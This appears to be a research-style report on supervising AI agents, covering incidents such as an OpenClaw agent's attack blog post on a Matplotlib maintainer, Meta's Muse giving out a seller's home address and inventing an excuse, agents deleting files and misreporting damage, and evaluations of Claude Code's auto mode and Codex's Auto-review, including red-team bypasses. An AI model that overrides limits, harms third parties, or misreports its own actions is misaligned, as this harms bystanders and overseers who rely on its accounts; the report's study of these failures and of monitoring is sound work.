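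Yue had asked for supervision, although people retell this case as a warning about unsupervised agents. Yan cites it to show that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced boundary. OpenClaw did offer enforced boundaries. The screenshots show the agent deleting mail by running commands, and in "ask" mode the program would have held any unlisted command for her approval. Giving the agent access to read mail but not delete it would also have prevented the deletions. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident.

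### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement. Willison (2026) notes that the agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the submission because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, and because he had written the task to help beginners join the project. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him.

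The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh quotes the owner's account at length in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment from another programmer, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

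Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it. He points out that the code submission, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the agent produced long posts faster than a person could have.

As a precaution, the owner ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, to keep personal data away from it. This did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent was supposed to publish online. The owner also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which made it harder for anyone else to notice a problem.

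Shambaugh bore the harm, while the agent's owner remains anonymous and seems to have lost very little. Shambaugh estimated in a post that a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations he had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. At that point he couldn't find out who owned the agent.

This owner plainly preferred not to be asked, but did want a record. The blog was partly meant to let the owner "just read what it was doing" instead of receiving messages. A record that the public sees at the same time as the owner comes too late to prevent this kind of harm. A standing rule that held every post for review would have given the owner a chance to stop it, though the owner would have had to read each post before it was published.

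### A home address sent to a buyer

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. He went into it "like a guinea pig", he says in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026). He entered his address as the pickup location. When he gave Muse access to his Marketplace messages, it offered him "allow once" and "always allow". He chose the second, which let Muse answer all later messages in his name. NTV's *Satış yapacaktı, yapay zeka pazarlık yapıp alıcıyı evine gönderdi* (2026), a Turkish news report, says he thought Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer.

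According to Lautier, in *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur*, Meta's AI agent Muse cut the price from 15 to 10 Canadian dollars without asking the seller, Robb, and gave the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer, Usman, drove for half an hour with his wife and daughter. When he texted that he had arrived, Muse replied, "Yep I'm here!", but Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, says that Usman left after 20 minutes and received an apology from Robb's account an hour later. Muse had also written the apology and made up the excuse in it.

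Muse told Robb about the visit late that night. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes him telling it not to agree to a pickup without checking with him. He also told it to stop giving out his address, then asked some friends to test whether it would comply. By his account, it sent the address to five people.

Usman thought he was talking to Robb, so he couldn't have prevented any of this, but Meta could have by requiring a fresh approval before Muse disclosed an address or arranged a meeting. David Singleton, a Meta engineering executive, said that when the company investigated similar reports, it found that Muse was following direct instructions and asking for permission properly. That is compatible with Robb's later account that he gave permission without realising how much it covered. Robb says Meta told him it would make the permissions clearer.

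Muse told Robb that it had wrongly taken his pickup location and automatic replies as permission to send the address. That explanation is weak evidence, since a model can produce a plausible account of its own behaviour without reliable knowledge of the cause. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* points out that establishing the cause would require a log or an explanation from Meta.

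The case also makes Muse's popularity weaker evidence about approval prompts. Muse is supposed to ask before it writes to someone in the user's name, but a user who has clicked "always allow" may rarely see the prompt again. There seem to be no public figures on how many users have done so.

### What 290 reports of damaged files add

Three cases could be flukes, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly involving coding agents. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. The researchers excluded cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They labelled every factor that contributed to each report, so the categories of contributing factors overlap.

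| Contributing cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Limits and checks in the software around the model | 218 |
| The model's own behaviour | 168 |
| User review | 105 |

User review covers the 80 reports involving auto-approve and the 31 involving unclear prompts, including six that involved both. In the other 25 reports with unclear prompts, the user had an approval prompt to read, but it didn't explain what the action would do.

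Prompts would have stopped only about 11 of the other 80 if these users had caught dangerous actions at the same 13.6% rate as Anthropic's testers. These users might have taken more care with their own files, but many of the commands probably looked less alarming than the ones Anthropic planted.

Faults in the surrounding software contributed to twice as many reports as user review did. In 77 of them, a rule covered one of the agent's tools but not another way of doing the same thing. Sandboxes were a factor in 41, sometimes because they blocked legitimate work and sometimes because the valuable files were inside them. People also turned the sandbox off altogether because of repeated requests to rerun a command outside it.

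Overly rigid limits had a similar effect. One user of the coding tool Cursor wanted the agent to remove duplicate files, but the only way to allow this was to switch off delete protection for everything else too. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Yue's problem was also fairly common. In 28 reports, the user's instruction dropped out of the agent's working text during a long session, and in 38 the agent still had the instruction but ignored it. A better model might fix the second problem, but it still couldn't follow an instruction that was missing from its working text.

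Of the reported incidents with a known outcome, 40% involved at least some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to undo. These outcomes are far worse than the mostly minor problems Tang and colleagues found in ordinary coding sessions. Both findings could be accurate, because people are much more likely to publicly report a wiped drive than a few hours of wasted work.

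### Malicious skills and exposed installations

OpenClaw users also face risks from what they install and how they set it up. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it examined, or about 12%. This is a share of the skills on offer, so users' chance of installing a malicious one is much lower if most of them stick to a few popular, honest skills.

Researchers had found 40,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. That would be 8% of all installations under the highest estimate in circulation, 500,000, and a larger share under any lower estimate. Outsiders can reach an exposed installation but haven't necessarily broken into it, so neither number is a count of victims.

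These figures are also weak evidence of what users want. Someone who installs a malicious skill presumably thought it was useful, and someone with an exposed installation may not know it is exposed. In 8% of the file-damage reports where the user's awareness is known, the affected user never noticed the harm. Most of those cases involved the theft of passwords or keys and came to light only because security researchers reported them.

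### Harm that users feel and harm that others feel

Users may change what they do next after being harmed themselves, but they change it after harm to other people only if they care about those people or have to answer to them.

The reactions in these cases fit that distinction. Robb, whose own address had gone to strangers, considerably reduced Muse's access to his apps, according to *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, Mediafax's Romanian report of an Associated Press story. MJ Rathbun's owner, whose data and identity were safe, gave the agent a brief instruction and left it running. But two people can't establish a pattern, and the owner called the project a "social experiment", so they may have wanted to see what would happen.

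Third parties can lose privacy even when the agent works well. Sataua notes that agents perform better with more information about the user, and perhaps also about the user's friends, family and colleagues. Those people may never learn that an agent has read their messages. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, says a user who later withdraws access can't take back information the agent has already accessed.

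Sometimes the user may not have agreed to the access either. Lautier reports that the columnist Jason Aten refused to let Muse's Mac app read his messages, then found that it had copied more than 187,000 rows from his message database. If Aten is right, his refusal didn't protect him or the people who had written to him.

An injured third party also needs someone to hold responsible. At a technology conference in March, Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, cited Yue's case when discussing what she called "accountability laundering", where a company blames its algorithm for the harm. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she wants audits that trace what went wrong and who is responsible. Such an audit would have helped Shambaugh only if it had identified the agent's owner, because the person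 harmed cannot use a log that stays with an anonymous owner.

### Why cases can't give a rate

Nobody knows how many sessions end without trouble, so researchers can't tell how dangerous these agents are. If the 158 incidents of confirmed file damage came from 1 million sessions, the rate would be about one in 6,300, and someone who ran five sessions a day could expect an incident every three and a half years. If they came from 1 billion sessions, the rate would be about one in 6.3 million, and hardly anyone would need to worry. The number of incidents is also too low by an unknown amount, because many people never report their losses.

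The best-known cases aren't typical either. Yue's post got nearly 10 million views, probably in large part because of her job. Robb talks to an audience about consumer technology for a living. Other cases stay hidden because the person harmed never learns that an agent was involved. If Robb hadn't explained what happened, Usman would probably have remembered him as a rude seller.

### Did the incidents change behaviour?

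If people run loosely supervised agents because they misjudge the risk, well-publicised incidents should lead some of them to stop or add checks. OpenClaw's usage shows little sign of this. The Matplotlib attack and Yue's deleted emails both made news in February 2026, but OpenClaw's traffic on OpenRouter kept rising until early April, and the craze in China came in March. Traffic later fell, but the two stories are unlikely to be the main cause, because the fall began more than a month after them. Growth might still have been faster without them.

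Muse's download figures allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian's figure of 3 million downloads as of 28 September, when the story was spreading. Sensor Tower estimated 10 million by mid-October. If the two figures are comparable, about 70% of those downloads came after the story broke. Meta was advertising heavily at the time, so the story could have put off many people without stopping the app's growth.

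Download counts also don't show how many people deleted the app. The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address* reports that calls to delete Muse spread widely on social media, and that the technology writer Ray Wong deleted it after reading Robb's post. There seem to be no public figures on how many others deleted it.

There is even less evidence on settings. Robb reduced his agent's access, as did some of the Reddit users who described failures to Ma and colleagues, but they were reacting to their own bad experiences. News of other people's bad experiences seems to have less effect. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found no extra caution among developers who knew of incidents, and around June, four months after Yue's post, standing permissions for shell commands were still becoming more common among Claude Code users. Programmers may reasonably have thought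 that a deleted inbox had little to do with their own work.

Companies have responded more visibly. Some employers banned OpenClaw, Meta promised to clarify Muse's permissions, and Mediafax reports that Apple has announced new protections for its Mac operating system, citing the greater risk to personal data as agents become more autonomous. Changes like these can also protect users who never heard about Yue or Robb, unless the changes are so inconvenient that people turn them off.

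## Products that keep the autonomy and change the oversight

Some companies now sell products that let the agent work alone, replacing constant approval prompts with other forms of oversight, mainly automated review and sandboxes. If users put up with weak oversight only to get a capable agent, they should be willing to accept these products, and early signs suggest that many are. But most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them.

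### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented form of automated review. According to Anthropic, many actions never reach the reviewer. Claude can read and search files without review, and edit files inside the project folder, where the programmer can inspect and reverse the changes later. Narrow permissions the user has already granted, such as one for running a code formatter, still apply. Auto mode ignores broad permissions, such as one for running any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

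A classifier checks every other action, including shell commands and web requests, before it runs. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If that answer is to block, it reasons through the case before deciding. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%, though it also let more dangerous actions through.

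The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is harder than deciding whether the action relates to the task. If someone asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), Claude might start deleting branches from the server the whole team uses. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. By default, only the user's current project is trusted, so the classifier treats sending code anywhere else as a possible leak until the user adds the destination to a trusted list.

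Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into approving an action, and it keeps text on a malicious page from reaching the classifier directly. But without that context, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. A separate filter scans incoming text for prompt injections and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

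When auto mode blocks an action, Claude has to find a safer way to continue or ask the user. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices, where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running in the background and can't ask anyone, it stops.

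### The rollout

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). Users who had chosen another default kept it, though some got a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on these plans for the computing the classifier uses, which removed one of the few drawbacks of being supervised this way.

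On 22 October the company announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Many more people who don't write code will then rely on automated review, but the published test results cover only Claude Code, where mistakes are easier to undo.

Enterprise customers are moving to auto mode more slowly. In August it was optional for them so that administrators had time to review it, and Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month. In late October Anthropic was still promising to email enterprise administrators before auto mode became the default for their organisations. Administrators can set the default themselves or turn auto mode off for everyone.

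### How many dangerous actions it misses

Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. Its miss rate in other tests varied with the kind of danger.

| Dangerous actions | Who ran the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of Claude going beyond its instructions | Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | 12%, then 7% after changes |

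The 17% miss rate is probably the best guide to everyday mistakes, because those cases came from real work. It is also the least precise, because it represents only about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Meta's Muse seems to have made a similar mistake when it treated Robb's "always allow" as permission to give out his address.

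Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the classifier. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. After the changes, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it would have missed before, but missed about 2% of those it would have caught.

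So the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had used to make its changes. But the 7% miss rate includes those attacks as well as the new ones, so it slightly understates how often auto mode misses new attacks. If auto mode originally missed 12% of the new attacks too, it would now miss nearly 8% of them. The attacks were also built to be hard to catch, so neither figure estimates how often auto mode fails in normal use.

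There is little independent evidence. Yan cites a benchmark called AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic found the same weakness in its own classifier.

### None of 720 prompt injections

Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against prompt injection. The tests covered 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

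| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with no checks | Attacks that succeeded with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

These results reflect the models' own resistance to attacks more than the effect of auto mode. If the 0.09% is an average over the three Claude models tested, only about two of 2,160 attacks succeeded without any checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Automated review helped Codex much more, stopping more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

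The result of zero successes in 720 attempts is also less conclusive than it sounds, because the attempts covered only 72 distinct scenarios. It is compatible with up to about 4% of similar attacks working. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an earlier Claude model, which should, if anything, have made them better suited to Claude than to Codex. But Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, so the test did not include the protections built into each company's browser extension.

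Anthropic acknowledged that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, Codex's automated review, the week before the results came out. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reply or a newer result on the same test.

Willison had wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. Less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that, by Rehberger's account, got past it 80% of the time. This result and Trajectory Labs' could both be right, because Trajectory Labs used attacks prepared in advance for a different model, while a determined attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works. A user whose agent reads email from strangers would therefore be unwise to rely on automated review alone.

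### Sandboxes and Codex's Auto-review

Codex combines automated review with a sandbox. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files, edit approved folders and run local commands without asking. To connect to the internet or edit files elsewhere, it has to request permission, and a second agent answers in the user's place. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes who reviews a request without giving the agent more access.

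OpenAI's reviewer receives more of the session than Claude Code's classifier does, including the agent's tool output. The extra context should help it interpret requests, but it also exposes the reviewer to any hostile text in that output. The reviewer stops the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. After a denial, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

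In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the sandbox handled all but 720, which a model reviewed. The model denied seven. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts.

In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review blocked 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. It also blocked 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but this fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included attempts to delete or tamper with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the additional misses weren't serious. They also warn that people had misled Auto-review in tests, and that it doesn't check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

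Users have to configure a sandbox to fit their work, which takes time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found reports of sandboxes blocking software tests, project builds and access to graphics chips. OpenAI advises users who get too many approval requests to widen the sandbox's boundary slightly, for example by adding one scratch folder, rather than allow every Python command.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares six coding tools, of which two turned the sandbox on by default, three left it to the user, and one had none. Programmers can adjust these settings themselves, but most people who want an agent to sort their email would need someone else to design the sandbox.

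### Do people choose automated review?

Auto mode is free on most plans and rarely interrupts, so it is a fairly good test of whether anyone wants no checks at all. People who still prefer bypass mode might think the classifier blocks too much useful work, or they might just not want a classifier.

Some people seem to choose automated review. Trębacz and colleagues report that by April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI staff used in the Codex desktop app, and that its share was growing. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypass mode.

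This evidence is promising but selective. OpenAI's staff were using their employer's product, and Anthropic chose which customers to write about. One of them, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so their use of it doesn't show much about what they wanted. The 25% increase in pull requests among adopters may also reflect the kind of people who switched rather than the effect of switching.

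No figure is available for how many bypass-mode users accepted Anthropic's offer to change their default. If most of them switched and kept the new setting, they probably wanted fewer interruptions and did not object to supervision.

### Versions for offices and personal use

In September 2026 the OpenClaw Foundation announced OpenClaw Enterprise, which is meant to make agents like OpenClaw acceptable to employers without reducing what they can do. Lin describes a central system for managing many agents, with a sandbox, automated review and detailed permissions. It isolates trusted work from untrusted work and keeps records on each agent from setup to removal. An organisation runs the software on its own servers and can replace the model, the sandbox or the program that runs the agent.

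This design could satisfy people who use OpenClaw to choose their own model and control their data, although the organisation would make those choices instead of the employee. The software hasn't reached version 1.0, and the foundation currently recommends it only for internal pilots. As of September, the foundation had not published an explanation of how the protections work together.

The pilots provide little evidence about demand. Lin names Red Hat and OpenAI, both of which helped develop the software, and doesn't say how many users there are. An OpenAI employee praises an internal agent that can trace a fault, write the repair and add it to the company's code. This shows that OpenAI is willing to give such an agent a lot of freedom, but it knows these systems far better than most employers do.

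For individuals, Claude Duet also relies on the auto mode classifier, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026). The agent never sees passwords directly, and another classifier checks each outgoing message for sensitive information. That check could protect both the user and people who appear in their email. Duet opened on 21 October as a preview with a waiting list. Anthropic didn't publish test results for the new classifier with the announcement.

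### What existing designs leave unsolved

Researchers have proposed many other ways to control agents. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals against three aims, and none achieved all three. Twelve reduced the effort required from users. Eleven stated their rules in a formal language, which software can interpret exactly. Twelve enforced their rules without relying on an AI model's judgment, either through ordinary software or by asking the user.

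For an agent managing an inbox, "Don't share anything private" is an easy instruction to write, but software can't enforce it without deciding what counts as private. Software could consistently enforce a formal rule listing which data may go to which addresses, but few people would want to write one. Michael and Roesner still think a design could meet all three aims, because existing proposals already combine them in pairs.

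Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Commercial agents usually did better on this.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 deployed agent systems. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could reach, 15 used approval prompts and 14 let users write rules. None of these methods combined strong protection with little effort. Permissions also tended to grow, since each "always allow" widened an agent's access and only Cursor and OpenClaw offered a way to narrow it again.

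Wang and colleagues found no system in their survey that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, and they cite this as evidence that human involvement is indispensable. That finding was soon out of date, because the survey covers the period up to April 2026, the month OpenAI released Auto-review, and Anthropic has since made a similar check the default for many of its customers. Approval prompts may also have been common because they are easy to build, whether or not they work.

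Their better argument is that some information exists only in the user's head, however good the model is. A model can't know whether someone still needs an old folder if nothing in the request or the files indicates it. This is a good reason to ask the user some questions, but not to ask about every command. Wang and colleagues themselves favour asking only about riskier actions.

### Trusting a reviewer you can't question

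With automated review, users have to trust decisions they may never see. The agent and its reviewer often come from the same company, which also writes the rules, runs many of the tests and benefits when the agent gets more work done. Michael and Roesner object that some products don't reveal when a model has made the decision, as when Claude's chat app created a draft without asking, despite its "Needs approval" setting.

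Vendors can fix much of this by disclosing more. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's policy and lets users and employers adapt it. Anthropic lets Claude Code users list the default rules and edit what the classifier trusts or blocks. Users of either coding tool can turn automated review off. Someone who gives Claude access to their files already trusts Anthropic a great deal, so adding its classifier requires little more trust.

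But users can't tell from published rules how a model will apply them. Anthropic's classifier has a rule about consent and still gets consent wrong. A reviewing model from the same company as the agent may also share its blind spots. OpenClaw users can choose a reviewing model from a different company, which might help, though nobody seems to have tested this.

On balance, the objection is a strong reason for vendors to disclose automated decisions and submit to tests they don't pay for, but a weaker reason to go back to approval prompts, because programmers rarely refuse them and often can't judge them.

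### Reversing what an agent did

Letting users undo an agent's actions is less intrusive than asking them to approve each one in advance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also saves the state of the files after each step, so the agent can see what a command changed and reverse it. The user sets access rules as the agent reaches new files, instead of writing them all at the start.

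The researchers gave agents using YoloFS 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. The agents noticed and repaired the damage in eight. In the other three, the change looked consistent with the task, but the original files stayed safe until the user accepted the result. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but they interrupted the user less often with it.

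YoloFS still depends on the user to reject those last three changes. In the experiment on hidden defects in finished code, participants fixed 39% of the defects, which suggests that many users would accept some of the damage. Undo also can't recover a stolen password or a sent email. For messages, the closest equivalent would be to hold each one for a while before sending it, much as Amazon gives customers 24 hours to cancel a purchase its assistant made.

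### What designers can learn

The evidence supports setting limits before a run, but the maker should set most of them. Yan found that people who set their own broad rules blocked less overreach than people who approved each action, largely because they postponed most decisions by choosing "ask". A product could instead start with narrow limits, such as letting the agent draft but not send emails to people the user has never emailed, or giving it read-only access, which would have saved Yue's mail.

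Plain-language limits are harder to enforce. Yan built software that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do, such as spend money or delete something. On 100 unfamiliar tools, it matched the human label for the main type of action 90% of the time, but matched the full set of labels only 69% of the time. If it mistakes a dangerous tool for a harmless one, the user's limit won't apply to that tool.

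Agents should also ask fewer questions and make each one more informative. A user would need more than six and a half hours to answer all 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, but less than two minutes to answer the three that Auto-review left for the user. These estimates assume the speed at which people answered the most informative prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. The remaining questions should be about decisions that the user can judge better than a model can, such as whether to spend money or contact someone new.

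Records of an agent's actions should come from software outside the agent, because agents often don't notice or admit their mistakes. In reports of damaged files where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and made false claims in another 11%. Salerno and colleagues found that users care about being able to work out what happened. They recommend keeping an agent's permissions separate from the user's instructions. A record that showed both would let the user see where the agent had gone too far.

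Finally, the safest practical settings should be on by default. OpenClaw's reviewing model helps only those who turn it on, and in June Michael and Roesner found that Auto-review was off by default in Codex. Anthropic's change in August protected people who had never opened the settings and left everyone else free to choose. A default that blocks too much would drive people back to bypass mode, so the 0.4% false-alarm rate may matter as much to safety as the miss rate.

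### Which designs protect other people

A user has less reason to maintain a protection that mainly benefits someone else, so it matters how much each design depends on the user's attention or goodwill.

| Design | Effect on people other than the user |
|---|---|
| Limits on sending and sharing | Protect their letters and addresses even if the user isn't watching |
| A few important questions | Help them only if the user considers their interests |
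| Records | Help them only if they, or someone acting for them, can get access |
| Undo | Restores shared files, but can't retrieve leaked information |
| Safe defaults | Protect them from users who never change the settings |

Auto mode has some rules that protect other people. Anthropic's list of actions it blocks by default includes changes to shared systems and to jobs the agent didn't create. But automated review mostly enforces what the user wants. OpenAI's reviewer will approve some risky actions if the user has explicitly requested them, which does little to protect anyone else those actions would harm.

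Claude Code is stricter about sending code or secrets to outside destinations. Its classifier is designed never to approve this, though a user who insists can leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Michael and Roesner found that only one of the 21 proposals addressed malicious users, so most of these designs would do little to protect someone in Shambaugh's position if the agent's owner had ordered the attack.
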